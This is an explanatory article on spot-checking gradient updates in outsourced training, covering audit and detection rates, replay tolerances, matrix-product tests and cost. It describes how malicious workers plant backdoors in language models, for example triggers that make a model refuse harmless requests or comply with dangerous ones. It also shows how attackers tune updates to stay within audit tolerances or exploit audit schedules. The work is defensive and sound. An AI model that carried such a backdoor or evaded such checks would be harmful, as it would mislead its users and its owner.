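# Auditing a Fraction of Gradient Updates in Distributed Training: Audit Rate, Detection Rate and Cost

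## What is being audited, and why not check every update?

Distributed training splits the training of a machine-learning model across many computers. Often a single company runs all of them, but a model owner, the party that wants the finished model, can also hand work to outsiders such as a cloud provider, volunteers, or strangers who are paid to lend their graphics processors (GPUs). These workers send back long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the worker computed them honestly. An audit is a check, by the owner or someone acting for the owner, that a worker computed a submitted result as agreed.

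Owners turn to outsiders because of the cost of training. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about monitoring this kind of training, cites about $4 million in cloud fees for one training run of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and notes that many consumer GPUs sit idle. Owners' limited computing power also restricts how much of the outsiders' work they can redo. An owner with enough computing power to recheck all of it could, in most cases, have trained the model alone.

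### A single update

Training proceeds in steps. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. At each step a worker takes a small batch of training examples, measures how wrong the model's answers are (the loss), works out which small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest (the gradient), and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The basic method, stochastic gradient descent, fits on one line:

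θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights before step t, Bₜ the batch, L the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. An update is what the worker submits for one step or round, either the gradient or the changed weights.

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the worker's judgement, so anyone who holds the same weights, batch and settings can redo the step and compare the results. This recomputation is called replay, and it is the simplest form of audit. The settings include the running averages of past gradients that optimisers such as AdamW carry from one step to the next, the learning rate schedule, and the position of the random number generator. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, stores all of these with every saved state, because leaving one out can make the replay diverge from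 the original run even when the starting weights match.

Replay tests only whether the worker followed the training recipe. If the agreed dataset contains harmful examples, a worker who trains on them faithfully passes, and Xia and colleagues put that case outside the scope of their audit. Replay also checks only the steps that are rerun. If one worker corrupts the weights and the next worker computes correctly from them, replaying the second step alone won't reveal the corruption. The owner has to audit the step where it happened, or a stretch of steps that includes it.

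### How owners share out the work

In federated learning, many clients (such as phones or hospitals) train at the same time, each on its own data, and a central server combines their updates into one. The data never leave the clients, which protects privacy but also means that an auditor does not have the batch Bₜ needed for a replay.

Crowdsourced training on data that the owner can see removes this obstacle. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021), an early and influential scheme for checking training by recomputation, describes an owner who sends each worker a few batches. The worker runs some gradient steps on them and regularly synchronises its weights with the owner. Since the owner knows which batches each worker received, it can replay any piece of the work. If a model is too big for one machine, the owner can split it into stages and give each worker a few layers. Workers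 then pass intermediate results to each other, and no worker computes a whole update.

In a third arrangement, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) study in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, the owner picks exactly one worker at each step, and the next worker starts from that worker's output. The owner has no other updates from the same step to compare it with, and no averaging dilutes a bad update. Hiring one provider for an entire fine-tuning job, the case that Xia and colleagues treat, raises the same problem with even fewer parties.

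### Honest, thrifty and malicious workers

An honest worker computes what the owner asked for, but its updates can still be wrong because hardware fails. An audit cannot always show whether a wrong update was an accident or an attack.

A worker who cares about the payment and not the model might save money by skipping steps, shrinking the batches, or swapping in a smaller, cheaper base model. Xia and colleagues list all three as ways to cheat. Dolatabadi and colleagues add the free-rider who submits trivial updates, or who stays inactive until training is nearly over and then claims a share of the result.

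A malicious worker wants to change the model, and sabotage is the crude way to do it. In one experiment by Dolatabadi and colleagues, workers who sent zeros in place of their intermediate results left the model with a loss of 11.8, compared with 3.8 in undisturbed training. An owner who watches the loss would notice that quickly. A subtler attack is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Seddik and colleagues plant one in an image classifier, using a patch of three by three pixels as the trigger. The model mistakes one class of object for another when the patch is in the picture, but otherwise classifies about as well as a clean model. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works.

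Language models can carry backdoors too. In *PoTS*, an earlier paper by the same group, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) trained small models either to refuse harmless instructions or to comply with dangerous ones when the trigger appeared. With a tenth of each batch poisoned, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model refused 56% of triggered instructions and 8% of ordinary ones, while a cleanly trained model refused almost none. The spread was wide, around 31 percentage points either way. The attack meant to produce dangerous answers did much worse. At the same poisoning rate, it worked on 18% of triggered requests and 15% of untriggered ones, so the trigger made little difference.

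Raising the poisoned share to a quarter of the batch increased triggered refusals to 88%, but the model also refused 32% of ordinary instructions, which any user would notice. An attacker therefore has a reason to keep each malicious update mild, and perhaps to spread the attack over several updates. Cleaning the finished model is not dependable either. The *PoTS* paper cites 2024 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors in language models survived safety training.

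### Filtering updates without recomputing them

When several workers submit updates for the same step, the owner can use robust aggregation, which combines the updates in a way that limits the influence of any one. The owner might take the median of the submitted values instead of the mean, clip every update that exceeds a set length, or use a rule such as Krum (2017), which keeps the update closest to its neighbours. These methods need little computation and work well against updates that stand out, but honest updates also differ from one another. *FedBlock* (2024), a proposal for defending federated learning, builds on the fact that clients hold different kinds of data, so their updates should diverge early in training even when every client is honest. A malicious update that stays within that natural spread looks like an honest one from a client with unusual data. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg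 showed in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that a disguised backdoor could pass three robust aggregation rules of the time and still work on more than 80% of triggered images. Robust aggregation also cannot be used when workers take turns updating the model, because it needs several updates for the same step.

### What it costs to check everything

Replay's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on a bad update standing out from the others. But it checks a step by redoing it, so checking every step means doing the training twice.

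Having the workers check each other appears to cost the same. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe a 2024 scheme by Lin Lu and colleagues that pairs each worker with a duplicate. Of 320 workers, 160 do new work and 160 repeat it, so the run goes at half the speed it could. Dolatabadi and colleagues quote about $1.21 an hour to rent a machine able to serve as one worker for a 4-billion-parameter model, so the 160 duplicates would cost around $194 an hour without advancing the training. They credit duplication with catching every attack in their comparison, which is fair if at least one worker in each pair is honest and the owner can find out which, but two workers who collude can agree on the same false result.

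A worker can use cryptography to prove a step correct without the owner redoing it, but Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, judge that producing such proofs step by step is usually too slow to be practical. Their example system takes just under a second per update on a model with 10 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the small Llama model above.

The *PoTS* method needs less computation because it recomputes only the last layers of the model and leaves the rest frozen, which makes a check about three times faster than a training step. Running this check on every update would still add roughly 30% to the owner's computing bill, and it would detect an attack only if the attack showed up in the last layers.

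### Checking a sample

The remaining option is to audit only some updates, chosen so that workers cannot know in advance which ones. Around 2001, long before anyone applied random spot-checks to gradients, Luis Sarmenta studied them for volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend spare computer time to a large calculation. Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that cloud storage clients have also used them to test whether a provider still holds their data intact.

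Applied to training, the practice has several names, among them selective auditing and spot-checking. In their 2026 paper Seddik and colleagues call it lazy verification. That term needs some care, because Jia and colleagues had used it in 2021 for something else: a worker with a private dataset holds the data back until a verifier asks for them. Here it means auditing each update only with some probability. Four quantities describe such a scheme:

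- The audit rate, v, is the probability that the owner audits a given update.
- The detection rate, d, is the probability that an audit exposes an update that is in fact malicious.
- The false rejection rate, r, is the probability that an audit rejects an honest update.
- The audit cost ratio, c, is the cost of auditing one update divided by the cost of computing it.

A translation agency that sends documents to freelancers works in much the same way. Suppose an editor rechecks one translation in ten (v = 0.1), catches nine out of ten of the bad ones they check (d = 0.9), wrongly sends back one good translation in a hundred (r = 0.01), and spends twenty minutes on a text that took the translator an hour (c = 1/3). Of 100 bad translations, the editor checks ten and catches nine, so 91 go out to customers.

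The detection rate d applies only to updates that are audited, so the chance of catching any particular malicious update is d multiplied by the audit rate v, here 9%. A detection rate of 90% can therefore sound far more reassuring than it should. Seddik and colleagues use these same two values in their experiments. Their formula for the malicious updates that get through is p′ = p(1 − vd), where p is the chance that the next update comes from a malicious worker.

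Their formula has no term for r, which means assuming that audits never reject honest work. Real audits sometimes do, partly because two machines can produce slightly different numbers from the same instructions. At the agency's rates, the owner would discard one honest update in a thousand (v × r = 0.001). This wastes a trivial amount of computation, but false rejections matter more if the worker also loses money or future work, because a worker who submits many thousands of honest updates will almost certainly be penalized for some of them.

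The cost ratio, c, varies most from one method to another. Replaying a single step from a saved copy of its starting state gives c = 1, and the *PoTS* check gives about 0.3. The ratio can exceed 1 in the system of Xia and colleagues, where the provider saves the full training state only at intervals, so auditing one step means replaying everything since the last saved state. With a saved state every ten steps, that averages 5.5 steps. The full procedure in *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying small research models, has a ratio of 1.5 to 2.3 relative to retraining the model once, because the verifier first carries out a complete training run for reference. Once that run and the scoring model built on it exist, checking a submission takes little more than a second, so the average ratio would be much lower for a verifier that checks many submissions against the same reference.

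Leaving such fixed costs aside, auditing adds v × c to the cost of training. At an audit rate of 10%, the *PoTS* check adds 3% and replaying single steps adds 10%. If the state is saved only every ten steps, replay adds 55%, unless several audits share the same stretch of replay.

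## How does an audit test one update, and how often is it right?

An audit can pass a malicious update or reject an honest one. The rate of each error depends largely on how the owner compares the worker's result with a recomputed one, because two computers rarely produce exactly the same result even when both do the computation correctly.

### Replaying logged steps

The Proof-of-Learning scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 is history as a system, but later audits still follow its pattern. The worker saves the model's weights every k steps. For each step it also logs which training examples were in the batch, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. To audit a stretch of k steps, the owner loads the saved weights θₜ from the start of the stretch, reruns the logged steps, and arrives at its own version, θ′ₜ₊ₖ, of the next saved weights.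 The stretch passes if

‖θ′ₜ₊ₖ − θₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ

The left side is the distance between the recomputed and submitted weights, for example the square root of the summed squared differences, and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues replay the stretches of training with the largest weight changes rather than random ones, but the comparison is the same.

To see how wide the tolerance δ has to be, they trained small image classifiers, replayed the training honestly, and compared the error with the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. The error stayed around 0.1% of that distance when they replayed one classifier's run a step at a time, but reached 95% when they replayed all 78,000 steps in one go. An honest copy of the whole run was therefore nearly as far from the original as an unrelated model, and a tolerance wide enough to accept it would accept almost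 anything. The owner has to replay short stretches from saved states instead. Saving the weights once per pass through the data (every 390 steps here), as many developers already do, kept the error well below the distance between independently trained models.

### Why honest replays disagree

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if you add from left to right, because each 0.004 is rounded away. It comes to 1.01 if you add the two small numbers first. A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, ran the same training on three types of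 NVIDIA GPU with the same software, data order and random seed, and the resulting weights still diverged.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips multiply and add in a single instruction that rounds once, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers very close to zero as exactly zero, but NVIDIA's don't by default. Different platforms also draw different random numbers from the same seed, and runs with different random numbers diverge immediately.

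Machine-learning software usually has a deterministic mode, but it makes a computation repeatable only on the same machine. When Jia and colleagues turned it on, the error over a whole run fell from 95% to 57% of the yardstick for one classifier and did not fall for the other. The mode also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

### What a tolerance does to the error rates

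Because of this drift, δ has to be above zero. The audit rejects any update, honest or malicious, that is further than δ from the replay, so raising δ lowers both r and d. If the owner sets δ so that 99.9% of honest replays fall within it, r is 0.1% and d is the share of malicious updates that fall outside it.

That share, d, depends on the attack as well as the test. If a worker skips half the batch, the update will fall far outside any sensible tolerance, but if a worker slightly alters an otherwise honest update, it may not. An attacker who knows δ can choose a deviation small enough to stay within it.

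Srivastava and colleagues note that researchers have forged proofs that rely on a tolerance. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded with tools for verifying training data, which rely instead on a model briefly fitting the examples it has just seen better than others. An owner can check the saved states for this brief overfitting using as little as 1.3% of the training compute. Srivastava and colleagues accept that the method withstands several known forgeries, but point out that it works only for supervised learning and that the overfitting may not always occur. The method is also better at showing that the claimed data was used than at showing that no other data was. The *PoTS* paper by Seddik and colleagues says that the method fails to detect backdoors, and Donaghy and colleagues give a likely reason: a few data points can be enough to plant one.

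### Recomputing only the last layers

In a training step, the forward pass runs the batch through the model to produce the loss, and the backward pass computes the gradient layer by layer from the last to the first. The backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *PoTS* recomputes only the last layers and keeps the rest frozen, so it can stop the backward pass early and avoid most of its computation. The auditor starts with the language-modelling head, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token, and can add the layers just before it. The update passes if the recomputed layers are within a set distance of the worker's.

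For a single step of plain gradient descent, computing only the head's gradient involves no approximation, because that gradient is the same whether or not the auditor also computes the gradients of the earlier layers. Over several steps, the frozen layers become outdated, and the check became less sensitive when Seddik and colleagues extended it from one step to four.

They tested it on four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using the refusal and jailbreak backdoors described earlier. All the experiments were in fine-tuning, on one type of GPU. For each experiment, they divided the attacker's distance from the auditor by an honest worker's distance. A ratio near 1 means that the attack is indistinguishable from honest work. With a tenth of the batch poisoned, the ratio for the head alone rose clearly in three of the four models. Workers who secretly ran three extra poisoned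 steps were easier to catch, with distances more than three times those for a single poisoned step.

The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where the ratio did not shift until half the batch was poisoned. The refusal backdoor also took hold most easily in this model of the four, so an owner who checked only the head would have missed the attack where it did the most harm at low doses. Checking a few more layers made the attack visible there, but took some extra work.

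In their 2026 paper, Seddik and colleagues set d at 0.9. The *PoTS* experiments neither support nor contradict that figure, because they show how far the distances moved but not how many poisoned or honest updates crossed a fixed threshold. Neither d nor r can be calculated without those counts. The 2026 paper's theory doesn't depend on *PoTS*, because it treats the check as an abstract oracle with some cost and some detection rate, but 0.9 is best read as an assumption. The figure of 30% of a step's cost has better support, though as a best case. The paper describes the check as "sometimes" three times faster than training, and checking more layers takes longer.

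*PoTS* has two other practical limits. It assumes that the auditor has the same hardware as the worker, which rules out most volunteer networks. It also works poorly with LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune with fewer resources by training small add-on matrices. LoRA leaves the original weights alone, so the layers that *PoTS* compares don't change.

### Testing matrix products

Most of the computation in training is multiplying large matrices, and an auditor can check a product without redoing it. Suppose a worker claims that A × B = C. The auditor picks a random vector x, computes (xᵀA)B, and compares it with xᵀC. *Maverick* (2026), a system for outsourcing language model inference, uses this test, which the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised.

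For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the worker reports a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With x = (1, 2), the auditor computes xAB = (105, 122) and xC = (105, 124), and detects the error because the results differ. The auditor would miss this error only if the second entry of x were zero.

The test saves work because it never multiplies two matrices together. For matrices with n rows and columns, the ordinary method takes n³ multiplications, while the test takes about 3n². At n = 3,000, that is 27 million instead of 27 billion. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/k, where k is the number of values each entry of x can take. With 2³¹ possible values, that is under one in two billion. The test saves nothing if B is a single column, because it then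 takes as long as the multiplication.

These guarantees hold for exact arithmetic on whole numbers. Training uses rounded decimals, so an auditor must either convert them to whole numbers or allow a tolerance, which could let an attacker make small changes undetected.

*GOAT* (2020), an early system for outsourced training, combined this test with random audits, a practice later called lazy verification. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot tamper with, supervises an untrusted GPU. It gives the GPU the random numbers for each batch, accepts the gradient that comes back, and clips it so that no single update can move the weights far. It also picks batches at random to verify, saving their intermediate results and queuing the checks so the GPU can carry on. The GPU has to send the results of its matrix products along with the gradients,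 and this extra data transfer offsets part of the owner's saving.

### Comparing gradients instead of weights

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates for a replay audit on somewhat larger models. In their system, a provider fine-tunes a model for an owner, who publishes the starting model, the data and the full recipe. The provider saves the training state after every stretch of k steps and publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes all the saved states and the finished model. A public source of randomness selects the stretches to audit only after the provider has published the commitment. Each saved state is the end of one stretch and the start of the next, so the provider can't alter the state between stretches.

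A committee replays each selected stretch of training, then computes the gradient on the same batch at both its own final state and the provider's. At each of 23 percentiles of the differences between the two gradients, from the 1st up to the maximum, the difference must stay below a limit, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient. Su and colleagues prefer this to a single distance because a large change to a few weights can barely affect a sum over millions. They compare gradients rather than weights because clipping and scaling shrink deviations before they reach the weights.

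They set the limits by replaying honest training on ten types of GPU and recording the largest differences. For the attack tests, they tripled these limits as a safety margin.

**False rejections.** In the worst of seven setups, the audit wrongly rejected 13 of the next 3,000 honest steps (0.433%) when it used no margin and took its limits from the first 100 steps. Su and colleagues also tested limits from one setup on another, this time with the margin. The average false rejection rate was 0.055%, but with limits calibrated on a mathematics dataset, the audit rejected 1.1% of honest stretches on a general instruction dataset. It is therefore worth recalibrating when the dataset changes.

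In tests of crude cheating, providers dropped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, computed at lower precision than agreed, or altered part of the input. The audit caught every case and rejected no honest stretch. Each test had 200 attacked stretches and 800 honest ones, so the counts alone are consistent with a miss rate of up to 1.5% or a false rejection rate r of up to 0.4%. Misses seem less likely than that, because the differences for single steps were typically between 700 and 2 million times the limit.

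**Attacks that aim to pass.** Su and colleagues also gave the provider knowledge of the limits. It adds to the honest gradient a second one that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer:

g = g_honest + λ g_target

λ sets the strength of the push. For each kind of audit, they looked for the largest λ at which an update would still pass, then trained for 100 steps at that value. They measured success on 100 cases where the model only narrowly preferred the right answer.

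*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) proposes one of the rival audits, in which several servers run the same stretches of training and the owner compares how the resulting models behave. If the owner checks m stretches of k steps out of T, the paper gives the chance of catching a single malicious step as m·k/T. This is the audit rate v, so the formula assumes that d = 1. With n servers, the audit adds m·k·(n − 1) steps, so checking 5% of a run with seven servers would add 30% to the computation.

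| Audit (Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model) | Largest λ that passes, by order of magnitude | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data test of Choi and colleagues | 1 | 86% |
| Seven servers, compared by behaviour | 0.1 | 64% |
| Distance between weights, single steps | 0.0001 | 0% |
| Gradient limits of Su and colleagues, single steps | 0.000001 | 0% |

Su and colleagues imitated the competing tests instead of running the full systems, and they chose the attack, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. Still, the first two rows show that d can be far from 1 when the attacker adapts.

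In the last row, the detection rate was zero because every update was designed to pass the audit. The attack still failed, because a push small enough to pass was too weak to change an answer. Over the experiment's 100 steps, the median attack closed about 1/70,000 of the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. If such pushes added up evenly, a million attacked steps would close about a seventh of the gap. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that very long runs should be tested separately.

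The value of d in p′ = p(1 − vd) therefore depends on both the attack and the test. It can be close to 1 for a provider who does less work than required and 0 for one who stays within the test's tolerance. In the second case, the owner should ask how much harm the provider can do within that tolerance.

The older method's tolerance becomes a bigger problem when each comparison covers more steps. When Su and colleagues compared weights over 2,000 steps at a time, the attack on Qwen3-4B always succeeded. On an image classifier, it succeeded 60% of the time even with single steps. With gradient limits, it failed at every length they tried.

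Auditing in long stretches also makes the system affordable. For a fine-tuning job of a million steps, Su and colleagues estimate that auditing 5% of the run in stretches of 2,000 steps adds 14.3% to the cost, which puts the cost ratio c just under 3. Auditing the same share in single steps would make the job 16 times as expensive as unaudited training. The replay would take no longer, but the provider would have to fingerprint a million saved states, and the committee would have to load and authenticate 50,000 pairs of them. Storage would rise from 46 gigabytes to 91 terabytes. A ratio of c = 1 for single-step replay leaves out all of this handling. Even these estimates are for a job that trains only 25 million of the model's 4 billion parameters.

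### Making replays match exactly

If two honest computations always gave identical results, the owner could set δ to zero. Any difference would prove a deviation, and an audited step would in principle have d = 1 and r = 0.

Srivastava and colleagues came close to this in 2024 for two small models, ResNet-50 and GPT-2. The trainer computes at higher precision than the model needs and rounds the result after each layer. Rounding usually removes the small differences between GPUs, but a value very near the midpoint between two roundings may round up on one machine and down on the other. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a midpoint, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The two runs matched exactly across three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long, and the log for each step was about 20 megabytes for GPT-2 and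 100 megabytes for ResNet-50. The auditor needed only around 20 to 25 of the logged choices per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

With exact matches, the parties can also settle a dispute by binary search. Both store fingerprints of their saved weights in a Merkle tree, where one short code at the top depends on every entry below. If the top codes differ, the parties compare the codes one level down and follow the branch where the codes differ, until they find two neighbouring saved states and agree on only the first. For a million saved states this takes about 20 rounds. A judge then needs to redo only the training between those two states.

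With the search, judging takes little computation, but the auditor still has to repeat the entire training before there is anything to compare. The scheme therefore suits a client who already suspects a provider better than an owner who wants to check a tenth of the updates as they arrive. A dishonest trainer can also influence the result slightly, because the auditor follows the rounding choices in the trainer's logs. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this lets a trainer pick among nearly identical models but not plant a backdoor of its choice, and they leave a full analysis to later work.

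Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, wrote software that prevents the differences from arising. It adds numbers in the same order on every machine, rounds by one convention, and computes each random number directly from the seed and its position. They used it to train a language model of 1.6 billion parameters on 48 GPUs over about a month. They published the data, the saved states and a fingerprint for every step, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary GPU or an Apple computer and compare the result bit for bit.

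Exact reproducibility adds to the cost of training rather than the cost of the audit. On the full cluster, the software ran at about a fifth of the speed of a well-optimised standard version. For the same money, an owner could train the model normally and replay the whole run four times, allowing for small numerical differences. Exact reproducibility makes more sense when many outsiders will check a public model, each on their own hardware, than when one owner wants to save on audits.

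### How false rejections add up

With a tolerance, r is above zero, and small values add up over many audits. If an owner audits n honest updates and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At r = 0.1%, 1,000 audits of honest work give a 63% chance of at least one false rejection. At the 0.433% that Su and colleagues found in their worst setup, the chance is 99%. Because n counts audits, a lower audit rate spreads this risk over more updates. At v = 0.1, a worker reaches 1,000 audits after about 10,000 updates. At that audit rate and r = 0.1%, a run as long as Donaghy and colleagues' (81,000 steps) would still produce about eight false rejections.

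Su and colleagues assume a 0.5% chance that an honest provider fails the audit of a whole job, and call this conservative. One of their recommended settings audits 25 stretches. With limits borrowed from another setup, an honest provider fails on average 0.055% of stretches, which gives a 1.4% chance of failing the whole audit. At the worst rate, 1.1% per stretch, the chance is 24%. The 0.5% figure holds only if the owner calibrates the limits for the job being audited.

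Keeping the risk below 1% over 1,000 audits requires an r of about 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence that a test meets this limit would take about 300,000 honest replays without a rejection, a hundred times as many as Su and colleagues ran for each setup.

How far an owner can trust a rejection also depends on how common malicious updates are. With d = 0.9 and r = 0.1%, about 90% of rejections are correct if one update in a hundred is malicious. If one in a thousand is malicious, only 47% are correct, and the rest reject honest updates.

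An owner can repeat the audit before accusing anyone, preferably on the same type of GPU as the worker's, where Srivastava and colleagues got identical results every time. Rounding differences come from the hardware, so on a different type of GPU, a worker with an unusual GPU may well fail the second audit for the same reason as the first. That repeat would probably not reduce r from one in a thousand to one in a million, as it would if the errors in the two audits were independent.

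## How do audit rate and detection rate change what gets through?

A malicious update can get into the model either because the owner doesn't audit it or because the audit misses the attack. Simple formulas give the frequency of each. Unless a paper is named as the source, the numbers below come from these formulas, not from experiments.

### One step at a time

Seddik and colleagues' 2026 experiments use a community in which half the workers are malicious (p = 0.5). The owner audits one update in ten (v = 0.1), and an audit exposes nine malicious updates in ten (d = 0.9). Ignoring false rejections, 1,000 steps produce on average:

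- 500 honest updates, which the owner accepts
- 450 malicious updates that the owner accepts without an audit
- 5 malicious updates that the owner audits and accepts by mistake
- 45 malicious updates that the owner audits and rejects

So 455 malicious updates get through. In general, a malicious worker's turn comes up with probability p, and the owner catches the update with probability v × d, which gives the formula of Seddik and colleagues:

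p′ = p(1 − vd)

They count every other step as honest, where q = 1 − p is the chance of picking an honest worker:

q′ = q + pvd

In the example, p′ is 0.455 and q′ is 0.545, so auditing a tenth of the updates lowers the malicious share of steps by only 4.5 percentage points. The strong protection that Seddik and colleagues report must come largely from penalizing caught workers, which reduces p itself.

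### What happens to a rejected update

The formula for q′ treats the 45 rejected updates as honest steps. This is correct only if the owner replaces each one with a correct update, and Seddik and colleagues describe the rejection but no replacement. If the owner discards the update without replacing it, the weights stay unchanged. The attack makes no progress in that step, but the model doesn't get an honest step either. In their theory, honest steps wear down an existing backdoor.

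With discarding, the 1,000 steps yield 955 accepted updates, of which 455 are malicious. The malicious share of accepted updates is

p(1 − vd) / (1 − pvd)

or 0.476 in the example, so the audits achieve about half of what p′ suggests. The gap grows with the audit rate and with the number of malicious workers. Suppose nine workers in ten are malicious and the owner audits every update at d = 0.9. Then p′ is a reassuring 0.09, but 47% of the accepted updates are malicious, because there are so few honest ones among them.

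If the test replays the whole step, the owner already has the correct update and can use it as the replacement. The *PoTS* check recomputes only the last layers, so the owner would have to compute the rest separately. Redoing 45 steps in every 1,000 adds 4.5% to the training computation, more than the 3% that the audits add. If one worker in a hundred were malicious instead of one in two, redoing steps would add only 0.09%. The owner could instead give the step to another worker, but that worker may be malicious too, so the malicious share of accepted updates would stay at 0.476.

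### Attacks that take several updates

If an attack needs more than one update, the owner has more than one chance to catch it. Let k now stand for the number of malicious updates. If the owner decides on each audit independently, and the tests also err independently, the chance that all k escape is

(1 − vd)ᵏ

With an audit rate of v = 0.1 and a detection rate of d = 0.9, a single malicious update goes undetected 91% of the time. Ten malicious updates all go undetected 39% of the time, and 49 all go undetected less than 1% of the time. On average, the owner accepts (1 − vd)/(vd) malicious updates before catching the first one, which is about ten at these rates.

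The owner can also vary the audit rate from step to step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a proposal for verifying privacy-preserving training on older GPUs, gives a formula for the chance that all malicious updates escape when the test never misses. If the test instead catches an audited malicious update with probability d, the chance that all k escape is (1 − v₁d)(1 − v₂d)…(1 − vₖd), where vᵢ is the audit rate at the step of the i-th malicious update.

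The effect of catching a malicious update depends on what the owner does next. In *GOAT*, the 2020 system that supervises a GPU from trusted hardware, the finished model gets no certificate if even one audit fails. The attacker therefore has to get all k malicious updates past the audits, which happens with probability (1 − vd)ᵏ. In the scheme of Seddik and colleagues, the owner rejects the update it caught and penalises the worker, but keeps the updates it accepted earlier. If five malicious updates are enough for a backdoor, there is a 62% chance that all five are in the model before the owner catches anything. The owner could go back to a state saved before the attack, but would lose the honest work done since then and would have to work out when the attack began.

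### Working back to an audit rate

An owner who wants to catch at least one of k malicious updates with probability P can rearrange the formula:

v = (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)) / d

For a 99% chance of detection at d = 0.9, the owner has to audit about 5% of updates if the attack takes 100 of them, 41% if it takes ten, and all of them if it takes two. If the attack takes only one update, no audit rate is enough, because the chance of catching a single update can't exceed d. For long attacks, v is roughly 4.6/(kd), so if the attacker needs half as many updates, the owner has to audit about twice as often.

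*GOAT* starts from the share of steps that the attacker corrupts, x. Each audit finds a corrupted step with probability xd, so n audits all find nothing with probability (1 − xd)ⁿ. For small rates this is nearly the same as the formula above, but it shows more clearly that the number of audits needed depends on x and not on the length of the run. If the attacker corrupts 0.5% of steps and the test never misses, about 1,840 audits give a 99.99% chance of catching at least one corrupted step. *GOAT* puts this at less than 1% of the steps when training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. In a run of 10,000 steps, it would be 18%.

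At a given audit rate, the chance of catching an attack depends on the number of corrupted steps, not their share of the run. In another example from *GOAT*, the attacker corrupts five steps in every hundred thousand, and an audit rate of about 10% is enough for 99.9% detection. This holds for a run of about 1.4 million steps, in which the attacker corrupts about 70. In a run of 100,000 steps with five corrupted, the same audit rate catches the attack 41% of the time.

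### When independence fails

The formula multiplies the same factor k times, and this is where it is most likely to mislead an owner. A detection rate of 0.9 could mean that the test catches any malicious update nine times in ten. It could also mean that the test always catches nine kinds of attack out of ten and never catches the tenth. A single audit has the same average success in both cases, but repeated audits don't. If the attacker is equally likely to use any of the ten kinds, the chance that all k updates escape is

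0.1 + 0.9(1 − v)ᵏ

At v = 0.1, an attack of 49 updates escapes 10.5% of the time rather than 1%. More auditing cannot bring that below 10%. An attacker who knows the test will choose the kind of attack it misses.

Repeated audits may all miss the same attack. Seddik and colleagues found a blind spot when they checked only the output layer of Llama-3.2-1B. An attacker who used only mild poisoning in that setup would probably pass every audit for the same reason, so the owner would learn no more from the tenth audit than from the first.

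The way the owner selects audits can also make them dependent. Suppose the owner replays training in blocks of ten steps and selects a tenth of the blocks. If an attacker fits ten malicious updates into one block, a single draw decides whether the owner checks any of them, and they all escape about 90% of the time. If the attacker spread them over ten blocks, they would all escape only 39% of the time. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore treats concentrating the damage in as few separately audited blocks as possible as the attacker's best plan. An owner who audits this way should set k to the number of blocks the attack touches, not the number of updates.

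The auditor also has to draw the sample after the worker has committed to a result. Otherwise the worker can confine its cheating to updates that won't be audited. For their detection formula to hold, Xia and colleagues explicitly require the set of violations to be final before the auditor draws the sample. Even partial knowledge of the audit schedule helps the worker. If an owner audits 20% of daytime updates and none at night, the average rate is 10%, but a worker who notices the pattern can attack every night without risking an audit.

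*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a subtler way for a provider to learn when it is being audited. An owner who audits during training has to use the provider's secure hardware, so the provider can see the audit happening and adjust its cheating. The paper recommends auditing after training where possible. But an owner who waits can't reject a bad update before other workers build on it, which is the purpose of checking updates as they arrive.

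Some dependence is harmless. An owner may prefer to audit exactly ten steps out of 200 instead of auditing each with a 5% chance, because this fixes the budget. For a test that never misses, Xia and colleagues give the chance of selecting at least one of k bad steps out of N with s audits as

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s steps from N. With ten audits in 200 steps, it comes to 22.83% for five bad steps and 40.85% for ten. Independent draws would give 22.62% and 40.13%. The fixed quota does slightly better because the number of audits never varies. With independent draws, the owner sometimes makes more than ten audits and sometimes fewer, and the extra audits add less to the chance of a catch than the missing ones take away.

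### What the audits cost

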